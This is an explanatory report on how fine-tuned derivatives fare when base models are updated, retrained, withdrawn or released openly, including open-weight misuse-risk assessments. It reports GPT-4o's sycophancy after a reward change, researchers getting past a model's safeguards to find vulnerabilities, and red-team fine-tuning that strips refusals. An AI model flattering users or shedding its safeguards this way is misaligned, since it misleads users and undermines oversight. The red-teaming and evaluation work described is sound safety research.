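The "right answers lost" columns give the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong. Copying the adapter to the refreshed base made predictions worse for 18 of the 19 people. The refresh had changed both the base's weights and how it represents word positions, so each layer of the adapter received inputs it had not been trained on.

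This is stronger evidence than the simulated updates in *ReLoRA*, because Alibaba released both versions of the base model. However, the people and the task are very different from those in a hospital, and 19 is a small sample.

### Retraining on the new base

Retraining is the most dependable option if the hospital has kept its transcripts and approved notes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the training itself takes about four hours on one GPU for one adapter. That is manageable for a hospital with one model, but a company that serves 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 GPU-hours after every update.

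Training an adapter for an updated base model can take less time if it starts from the old adapter. Xu and colleagues build their starting point by scaling the old adapter and the change in the base model, then combining them. They keep the new adapter close to this point at first, then let it move more freely. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the adapter reached 91% accuracy in about 8 hours, compared with 71 hours from scratch. The method also requires a search for good scaling factors, which took about 76 minutes on another dataset. Final accuracy was slightly higher, averaging 89.9% across six tasks, compared with 88.8% from scratch.

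Lin and colleagues also found that moving D first and then fine-tuning gave faster learning and usually better results than fine-tuning the new base alone. The sum that had fallen to 19.6% rose to 78.6% with further training. Part of the benefit may come from extra training, since D and the second round of fine-tuning used the same examples. The team also carried fine-tuning through a series of updates by moving D to each new base, training again and calculating a new D for the next one. This did about as well as starting from the previous version's D alone, and did clearly better on one checkpoint.

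Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. After the refresh, retraining from the old adapter gave accuracy a point lower than retraining from a new adapter trained on other people's films. Xu and colleagues lacked the hardware to update every weight, so they simulated their base updates by training small added matrices, which may have made their old and new bases unusually compatible. The hospital might save time by starting from its old D, but it should also try starting without it.

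If the new base has a different architecture, D does not fit at all. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has 32 layers instead of Qwen3-4B's 36, and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. *LoRASuite* proposes matching the most similar layers of the two models, converting the adapter and then briefly fine-tuning it. When Chen and colleagues tried the conversion step on an upgrade between two of Microsoft's Phi models, the new base's accuracy fell from 26.3% with no adapter to 8.9% with the converted one. Fine-tuning the converted adapter on 100 labelled films raised accuracy only to 26.2%. The test may be unfair, because they had to write the code themselves from the published equations.

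Their own method, Heirloom, avoids the problem by transferring behaviour instead of weights. The old model predicts tags for films that the person has already seen, and the new model learns to give the same probabilities. The phone has to keep the film descriptions but not the tags the person chose, which is better for privacy. On one phone, an upgrade took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

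Most of the benefit disappeared when the old personal model was replaced with one that had not learned the person's preferences, so the new model was evidently learning from the old one, not just from the films. But it also learned the old model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that imitating the old model tends to preserve both right and wrong answers, while retraining on the original tags corrects more of the wrong ones.

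This is a serious drawback if the update is meant to correct a fault. If the hospital used its old note-taker to write the training notes, that model would write "milligrams" wherever a doctor had said "micrograms", and the corrected base would learn the error again. The hospital would have to find those transcripts and correct their notes by hand, or leave them out. It could find the obvious ones by searching for "micrograms", but it wouldn't know what to search for if nobody had described the fault precisely.

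Retraining can introduce new errors. On the new architecture, it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, but the retrained model was wrong on 15% of the cases the old model had got right. Some of this is chance, since repeating the same training could change a person's accuracy by two or three points. But a hospital that retrains to correct one dose could get new errors in notes its doctors had already checked, and a better average score would hide them. It should therefore keep old transcripts with correct notes and compare the old and new models on each one.

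### Deleting training data

A developer may also change a base model to remove the effect of some of its training data, for example because the data infringed copyright, included someone's medical records or was illegal to possess. Deleting the files does not change the model's weights, so the developer has to train the base again without them or use unlearning on the finished model.

Let B₀ be the weights the developer would have got without the deleted records, and R the difference the records made, so that B = B₀ + R. The hospital's derivative is B₀ + R + D, where D is the hospital's change to B. If the developer retrains and publishes B₀, the hospital's file still contains R. Someone who asked the developer to delete her records could find that an old derivative still reveals information about her, even though the new base doesn't.

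The hospital could subtract R if it knew R exactly, but nobody can calculate it exactly because two training runs differ for many reasons besides the deleted records. The hospital could instead add D to the new base, but D may depend on what the original base learned from those records. For example, if the original base had learned the names of rare drugs from a deleted textbook, the hospital's fine-tuning wouldn't have needed to teach them, so B₀ + D might get them wrong.

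Retraining every derivative would be expensive, and retraining may not always change a derivative much. In an MIT master's thesis, *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, Struckman (2025) studied deletions from the training data of image models that were then fine-tuned to recognise dog breeds or aircraft manufacturers. The effect of a deletion depended strongly on how the deleted data related to the derivative's task. If the same holds for language models, deleting a collection of poems might make little difference to a note-taker, while deleting medical textbooks could change it a lot.

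Struckman found that changes in accuracy, differences in outputs, and simple measures of similarity between the models' internal representations were not enough to predict which deletions mattered to a derivative. A measure that compared the whole distribution of those representations did much better, and it did not require retraining the derivative first. The base model's developer could perhaps use a similar measure to tell downstream developers which of them need to act, although the tasks in the study were small and controlled.

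But the measure shows whether a deletion would noticeably change how a derivative performs its task, which is not the main concern of someone who wants her records removed. A dog classifier might recognise breeds equally well with or without her photographs, but its weights would still have come from a model trained on them. If the developer deleted the data to improve accuracy, an unaffected derivative can stay as it is, but if the purpose was to protect her privacy, someone has to test whether the derivative reveals anything about her.

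Unlearning changes the base less than retraining from scratch does, so the old fine-tuning is more likely to work on the new base. The change may also be easier to undo, as O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking, a related method. A hospital that retrained on an unlearned base would therefore need to check that its own training had not brought the deleted material back. Training the new model to imitate the old derivative could also bring it back, since the old derivative learned from the material and may reproduce it.

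A new base also can't remove the influence of data that the hospital itself trained on. If a patient asked the hospital to remove her consultation from its training data, the hospital would have to train a new D without her transcript, because the consultation's influence is in D, which the hospital would carry to each new base. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was used to train an adapter.

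### Whether a safety correction carries over

None of these transfer experiments tested whether a safety correction in a new base survives when someone adds old fine-tuning to it. Lin and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following; Xu and colleagues tested classification and reasoning; and Chen and colleagues tested film tags, product ratings and headlines. Meta's instruction tuning presumably included some training to refuse harmful requests, but the ten Llama tests did not measure refusals.

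The nearest evidence comes from RESTA, a repair method that moves a change in the other direction. It restored some refusals in existing derivatives, so at least one kind of safety change can be added to fine-tuned weights. A particular correction to a base model may still not survive whatever D a hospital has.

Some corrections are probably more likely to survive than others. The hospital's training data hardly mentioned micrograms, so its D is unlikely to interfere with a correction to that dose. But ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so it may offset a correction that strengthens them. If U raises a model's score for refusing by 0.5 and D lowers it by 0.3, applying both raises the score by only 0.2, even if the two changes don't interact.

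Researchers' usual tests might not detect this. A fault that affects one transcript in a thousand changes overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the difference between two identical training runs in the film experiments. A useful experiment would measure the fault itself in at least four models: the old base, the corrected base, the old derivative and the sum. Suppose that, on 1,000 transcripts that mention micrograms, the old base makes the error 40 times, the corrected base twice and the old derivative 35 times. Most of the correction has survived if the sum makes the error 5 times, but very little has if it does so 30 times.

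Researchers would also need to repeat this with many derivatives and several kinds of correction, and to include a retrained model for comparison. The hospital's task is much easier because it only needs to know about its own model. It can write a few hundred test transcripts with known doses, run the old derivative and each candidate replacement on them, and have a doctor or pharmacist check the units.

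## What happens when a developer changes, withdraws or abandons a model

A hospital can test a new base model at its own pace only if the old one keeps running. The hospital decides how long to keep running a model it has downloaded, but the provider usually decides how long a hosted model stays available, and in one recent case a government decided.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle.

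OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so this probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released it anyway.

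By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users didn't have to install anything or even know about the fault.

The repair was fast, but it was also easy because OpenAI had a better version from the week before. If the fault had been in GPT-4o since pretraining, the company would have had to train a correction. OpenAI's control over the model had also caused the fault to spread.

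A hospital using the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o would have kept the version it had tested. ChatGPT users had to rely on OpenAI to respond to their requests. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February.

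### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards intended for selected cybersecurity organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

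Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in making this claim, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could check. If Anthropic is right, the order deprived customers of Fable 5 but did little to limit what attackers could do.

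About 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument three days after the shutdown, when they wrote in a letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline, and cited the ban as evidence that people could not rely on American models. It had a commercial reason to say this too, but a hospital running GLM-5.2 on its own server would have been hard to cut off. A government could order the hospital to stop using the model, but it would have to find each user and enforce the order against them separately.

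The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, 19 days after the shutdown, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services with a new classifier to block risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who had done nothing wrong therefore got a somewhat less useful service and could not decline the change.

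The same control would have been very valuable if the technique had been dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The suspension probably did less damage than a later one would have. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could stop a lot of clinical work overnight.

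### The retirement of hosted fine-tuned models

A provider can also shut down a working derivative by retiring its base model. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models on 14 January 2027. Every fine-tuned version will shut down with its base. Customers got three months' notice instead of the usual minimum of six months, which OpenAI says it may shorten for safety or compliance reasons.

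Suppose the hospital had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take notes. It can't take the tuned weights elsewhere, and it is running out of time to train a replacement at OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service in steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there could not start.
- From 2 July, customers who had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days could not start new training either.
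- From 6 January 2027, no existing self-serve customer will be able to.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. The hospital would probably have to adapt it with prompts alone. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer complained that GPT-4.1 models were the only ones still open to fine-tuning on example replies, and asked whether the money already spent on training had been wasted. Some customers may be able to keep a model running on dedicated capacity by arranging it with OpenAI's sales team.

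Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, plans to run fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI. But customers moving from OpenAI had to bring their training data and fine-tune the model again. New customers had to start by 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI told developers it was closing its own fine-tuning platform.

These shutdowns also remove any faults the old models had. If GPT-4.1 sometimes confused micrograms with milligrams, shutting it down would end that mistake in every derivative on OpenAI's servers on the same day. But the hospital would lose a working note-taker and have to check the replacement for mistakes.

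### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION-5B is a dataset of more than five billion links to images, each paired with a caption. In December 2023, as 404 Media reported, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION, the group that published the dataset, took it down. By then, developers had used LAION's data to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which IEEE Spectrum says the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI.

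Taking down the dataset did not change these models, so Stanford's David Thiel wanted websites to act on the models too. According to Fortune (2023), he said that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly versions that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images.

Runway's version stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reports that Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, around the time LAION released a cleaned dataset. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models", so it may not have been a response to Stanford's findings. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

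Other copies of the model remained, as did the models people had built on it. A Hugging Face user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a notice titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down* on a related model's page, telling people that Runway's version was gone and to use another. IEEE Spectrum names Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, among the platforms that have hosted the model.

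Runway's removal of the model most inconvenienced developers whose software downloaded it from its page. *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff*, on tianpan.co, recommends specifying an exact version, which protects developers if someone changes the files but not if the owner deletes the whole page. Developers need a saved copy to be safe from deletion.

The removal may have deterred some newcomers who wanted to make abuse images, but it did not affect people who already had the model. It would have done more good in December 2023, before another eight months of downloads, and even more if every large platform had removed its copies at the same time.

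### Llama after Meta moved on

Meta has not withdrawn its Llama models, but it has shifted its focus away from them. *Muse Wonder, Muse Spark, and Muse Ember* (Guinness, 2026) says that Llama 4 was already behind DeepSeek V3 and other leading open models when it came out in April 2025. Meta had also announced a larger version, Behemoth, but never released it. By June, Meta was reorganising its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

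The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, but Meta did not publish the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, but adds that Mark Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family. Meta has since published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that runs on a powerful home computer. Meta offers its most capable model, Muse Wonder, only through its own services.

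A hospital that built its note-taker on Llama 3.1 can keep using it unchanged. It can still download the original weights, and Meta still publishes instructions and licence terms for Llama 2 through Llama 4. But Guinness describes the models as out of date, and the hospital has little reason to expect a corrected version if it finds a fault. Muse Glimmer is unlikely to be an easy update, because Meta describes the Muse family as a ground-up overhaul. The hospital would probably have to retrain its note-taker instead of moving the old fine-tuning across.

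Llama users who rent access from another company have less time to switch models. In June 2026 Novita AI (2026) gave customers 15 days to stop using its hosted versions of Llama 3, and suggested Llama 3.1 and 3.3 instead. In May Cloudflare (2026) listed older open models that it planned to retire. It kept several Llama models, including a version of Llama 2 that works with customers' adapters. It warned that it might later retire the models that support adapters, but promised to give customers time to train new adapters first.

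For these customers, an open-weight model can become unavailable with less notice than one of OpenAI's. But unlike OpenAI's customers, they can rent the same weights from another company or run them on their own hardware. A hospital with its own copy of its adapter could have its system working again as soon as it had set up a new server, without retraining anything.

### The power to repair and the power to disrupt

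| Event | Who made the change | Who received it | Could downstream developers refuse it? | Could anyone stop a harmful version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | People using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Yes, by using a dated snapshot; people in ChatGPT could not | Yes, OpenAI restored the old version within five days |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Anthropic, under a government order | Every customer | No | Yes, almost at once |
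| Retirement of tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, January 2027 | OpenAI | Every customer still using one there | No, though some may be able to buy more time | Yes, on OpenAI's servers |
| Removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Runway | People who fetched it from Runway's page | Yes, by using another copy | Only on Runway's page |
| Meta's move from Llama to Muse, 2025–26 | Meta | Nobody automatically | Yes, by keeping Llama | No, not in existing copies |

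OpenAI could repair GPT-4o over a few days because it could replace the model without asking its customers. It can shut down the hospital's tuned model for the same reason. A provider that needed each customer's consent would disrupt fewer customers, but its repairs would spread more slowly, and some customers would never install them.

Providers could still limit the disruption by keeping to longer notice periods. They could also let customers download the weights they have tuned, as Thinking Machines does. Another option is to let customers refuse ordinary updates but not safety corrections, though someone would have to decide which updates are about safety. Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Flattery was not a reason to stop a launch, although OpenAI now says it will treat such behaviour as one. A provider could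 also call an unpopular change a safety correction to prevent customers from refusing it.

Contracts would not have helped much with Fable 5, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. A downloaded model has a clear advantage in this situation.

But a hospital that runs its own model has to do for itself what OpenAI did that weekend. Someone has to monitor the notes, recognise a fault and put a better version in place. If the fault came with a recent update, the hospital can go back to the previous version in minutes, provided it saved a copy. The hospital may take months to notice a fault that was there from the start, and it can't count on the developer to point it out.

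A hospital could combine the two arrangements, using a hosted model for its daily work and keeping an open-weight one on its own server, already tested on its transcripts, in case the hosted one became unavailable. The backup might produce worse notes, and the hospital would pay for hardware it hardly used, but that may well be worth the money for a service that doctors rely on every day.

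## How much risk each new open release adds

A developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so it has to estimate beforehand how much harm the release will make possible. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both did this by comparing their models with what people could already download or buy. A model adds little risk by repeating something a poisoner could learn from a search engine.

### What marginal risk means

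The idea of marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The definition excludes honest mistakes like the hospital's dosage error.

They ask analysts to name the threat and who is behind it, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, and consider how defences could adapt. Analysts should also state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases:

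| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers or governments look for flaws to exploit | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
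| What open models add | No known use by attackers | Non-experts can use a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person |
| How defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first | Sites can remove models made for this purpose, but general image models run on a phone |

They judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. They based the first judgment on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024 but needs to be checked again. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

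Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare new models systematically with existing ones.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

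Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled team with at least a million dollars' worth of computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser and data on laboratory work, and in hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

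OpenAI's released models score about zero on one test covering the stages of making a biological threat, because they refuse to answer. The retrained model beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%, so testing only the released version would have revealed very little about what an attacker could get by retraining it. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

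Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model by a small margin. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model and about the same as o3. In hacking, it scored below o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

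OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

The comparison may overstate the risk gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models in the same way. An attacker could probably get more out of them than their scores suggest. But the comparison may also understate the added risk, because in biology OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what someone might extract from the closed model by jailbreaking it. Ordinary customers did not have that version, and OpenAI could ban any who misused the one they had. gpt-oss may have added more risk when compared with what an attacker could reliably get from o3.

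The study also couldn't measure harm directly. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, and they used fairly simple tools. They call their estimate of the added risk small but noisy.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

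Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and reports that the model's results on internal tests were in line with those of other open models. The tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to use that knowledge, direct requests for harmful content, and tasks in which the model used software tools. They also included a set that paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

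Four outside organisations examined Inkling before release: Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Thinking Machines says that where they tested the model's safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

Neither they nor the company's own fine-tuning study, which trained away Inkling's refusals, found dangerous abilities meaningfully beyond those of existing open models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

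Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study, as described, was narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, but Thinking Machines does not mention doing this with Inkling. An attacker willing to pay for that training might get more harmful ability from Inkling than the study found. The company considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, could make harmful abilities easier to use, but it published no measurements.

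Outsiders also can't see how close the comparison was, because Thinking Machines gives no scores for its weapons and hacking tests. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does give scores for resisting harmful prompts. On one adversarial test, Inkling scored 78.0%, slightly above the best of five other open models. But the company says people can train away this kind of safeguard. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) remarked that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

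### Why small additions can add up

Both companies asked how far their model went beyond those already available. Each new release changes the answer for the next one.

Suppose the dangerous capability available to everyone is 100 on some invented scale, and a developer may publish any model that raises it by no more than 5%. The first release takes it to 105 and the second to 110.25. After ten releases it is

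100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

so what is available has risen by about 63%, although every developer kept to the rule. After fifteen it has more than doubled. Releases that merely match existing models add nothing on this scale, so what matters is how many of them move it.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the baseline in OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss "a moving target" and object that OpenAI applied its own framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues had themselves warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level with no large step along the way, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

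One remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed starting point. If the limit were 15% above the original 100, the third release, at about 116, would fail. This stops the drift, but the third developer might reasonably complain that its model failed because of risk added by the first two releases. The starting point would also become outdated as defences improved. A limit based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, has a clearer justification, though testers have to agree on when a model has reached it.

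Developers can reply that withholding one model achieves little when people can already download comparable ones. Thinking Machines makes this argument about Inkling, and adds that defenders already face models that are at least as capable. The argument is correct for a single model, because an attacker who can't get Inkling will use something else.

Models with similar scores can differ in how much they cost to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek's open V4-Pro with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, which did about equally well on a set of short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. A new open model could therefore add risk by being much cheaper to run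 than its rivals, even if it is no more capable, and comparing scores alone would not show this.

The developer of the strongest open model also can't use this reply, since nothing comparable is available yet. If a rival will publish an equally strong model in four months, holding back delays access to that capability by only four months. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders can use it to repair their systems.

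### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Its *Open-weight models* lists an estimate, dated 29 May 2026, that the strongest open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

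A change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the whole gap. The index measures general ability, which may not predict how well a model hacks or plans an attack.

AISI measured hacking ability directly and estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model published in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February 2026 on 70 short tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it used few such simulations. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models' abilities because it made no special effort to get the most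 out of them.

These estimates measure how long open models took to reach levels that closed models had already reached, so they can't show how long the next step will take. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

Defenders can use the gap between closed and open models to prepare. A hospital with an unrepaired flaw in its patient records system might have four months between the first closed model that can exploit it and the first open one. Many organisations would struggle to find and fix all their flaws in that time.

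### Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one part of the evaluation, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the previous leading open model, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

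The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

Kimi K3 therefore added little beyond the best closed models but clearly exceeded the other open ones. The relevant comparison depends on which models an attacker can use. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and GLM-5.2 had refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. For someone without special access to a closed model, the practical gap between closed and open models may be smaller than the scores suggest.

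The institutes call their results preliminary. The simulated network was built with a route through it and had no defenders, so the completed attack suggests more danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. They also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights. The security company Irregular tested a copy that it ran itself and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open model Irregular had tested that completed any scenario in a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026, which fits a gap of several months between closed and open models. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set, which involves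 finding flaws in real systems, but solved nothing in it.

### Harm that has already happened

The best-documented harm is the synthetic child sexual abuse imagery that people make with modified open image models. Casper and colleagues call these models the most common tools for making it, based partly on 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet.

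This harm comes from derivatives. Someone fine-tunes a general image generator to produce abuse imagery and shares the result, which others can then use without knowing how to train a model. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern with sexual images of adults who had not consented, and cite several real incidents. A provider could refuse such requests on a hosted model, though perhaps not reliably. Open weights clearly made this kind of abuse easier, but the evidence does not show how many images people would have made with other tools.

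Researchers have more evidence of altered text models than of what people did with them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of models derived from gpt-oss among the thousands on Hugging Face with their refusals removed. Casper and colleagues cite research that found derivatives trained specifically for malicious tasks. But people download uncensored models for many reasons, including fiction and security work, so the number of listings is a poor measure of harm.

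Large-scale attacks with biological weapons or automated hacking have so far only been forecast. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and that this should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. They are mostly right, because rare events are hard to learn from. Suppose open models had doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%. A year without an attack would still be 98% likely, compared with 99% before, so it would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. This argument doesn't apply to frequent crimes such as fraud. If open models had greatly increased those, investigators with good records of the tools criminals used should be able to detect it.

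### Why there is no net figure

Nobody has measured the benefits well either. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open models contribute to the economy, so they turned to related estimates. In these, open science was worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU, and open-source software was expected to add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Neither estimate is about open-weight models. A hospital may save money by adapting an open model instead of renting one, but it might have got most of the same benefit from a hosted service. As with marginal risk, the benefit of openness is only what it adds beyond that alternative.

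The security benefits are no easier to add up. Having GLM-5.2 clearly helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, but one case can't show how often open models help defenders or how much damage they prevent.

A count of abuse images would not capture the harm to the people in them. The tests of Kimi K3 measure how far the model gets in a simulated attack. Estimating expected losses from those results would require knowing how many people would try such attacks on real networks and how often they would be stopped. For biology, researchers have scores on stand-in tests but no incidents to check them against.

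Even with all these numbers, Kapoor and colleagues' framework would not produce a decision. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it leaves out unforeseen risks and what people lose when a developer withholds a model. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, Hugging Face would have had to find another model that would read the attack log, and nobody has estimated how much that would have delayed its investigation.

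## Who can trace a derivative and who is legally responsible for it

A developer that finds a fault in a model after release can warn only the people it can identify, and a court or regulator also has to identify who is responsible. Hugging Face lets people who upload a model declare which model they started from, which makes many derivatives traceable. But if a hospital builds a note-taker from a base model and never uploads it, the base model's developer has to find it some other way. European and American law mostly doesn't require anyone to try to trace derivatives.

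### Family trees on Hugging Face

A derivative's page can carry a tag that names its parent and shows whether the uploader fine-tuned, compressed or merged the parent, or made an adapter for it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these declarations to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site, with a line from each parent to its children.

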